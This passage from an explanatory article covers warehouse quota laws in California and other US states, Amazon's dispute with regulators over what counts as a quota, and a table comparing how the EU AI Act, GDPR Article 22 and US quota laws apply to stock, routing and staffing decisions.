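The United States has no general federal law on software that assigns work, but several states regulate warehouse quotas. California's law, in force since 2022, requires large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of each quota they must meet. It forbids quotas that prevent people from taking breaks or using the toilet, and lets workers request their own speed data. Tech.co's *California Law Makes Amazon Disclose Worker Productivity Algorithms* calls the law a step in the right direction. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws.

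Employers and regulators disagree about what a quota is. In June 2024, California fined Amazon about $5.9 million over two warehouses. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Fights States on Defining Quotas in Warehouse Safety Laws*, the state's labour commissioner said that Amazon judged workers partly by comparing them with their colleagues, and that this was exactly what the law was meant to prevent. Amazon denied that it uses fixed quotas and appealed. Bill Wahoff, a lawyer who represents employers, told Bloomberg Law that a warehouse can have performance expectations that aren't quotas.

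The commissioner's argument is stronger as far as workers are concerned. If an employer warns the slowest 5% each week, the threshold rises when everyone speeds up, and nobody can know in advance how many parcels will be enough. Such a rule can put more pressure on people than a fixed number, even though no number appears in writing.

A staffing recommendation isn't itself a quota, so these laws don't stop Amazon from enforcing it. They become relevant when moving a worker to another station changes the pace she has to meet. Someone who works at three stations in one day may have three quotas, and California's law would entitle her to a written description of each.

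In September 2026, California adopted a law on dismissals based solely on AI. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill in October 2025, objecting that its notice requirements would cover innocuous tools. Like Article 22, rules against purely automatic firing depend on how much a person must contribute before the decision counts as human. They also largely fail to address the dispute at Amazon, because the managers there were arguing about which workers should pack and which should load.

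### Stock, routes and people

Almost none of these rules cover ordinary stock and route decisions. The AI Act's high-risk list doesn't include them, and a fixed ordering formula written by people generally isn't AI under the Act. A retailer must still follow other laws, such as those on food safety, competition and drivers' hours, but these apply whether a person or a program makes the decision.

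| Decision | High-risk under the EU AI Act? | Covered by GDPR Article 22? | Covered by US quota laws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many kettles to order | No | No | No |
| A van's route, from addresses and traffic alone | No | No | No |
| How many people to put in packing | Probably not | No | Only if it changes a worker's target |
| Which worker to move, based on her speed | Yes | Rarely, as one move has little effect | Only if it changes her target |
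| Scoring each worker's pace | Yes | If serious consequences follow automatically | Yes, if she can be punished for falling short |
| Dismissing a worker | Yes | Yes, if no person really decides | Yes, if the reason is a missed quota |

A program can move down this table without anyone planning it. A route optimiser that uses only addresses is a logistics tool. But if the company adds each driver's past speed, so that drivers who finish early get more stops the next day, the program allocates work by individual behaviour and the company has to treat it as staffing software.
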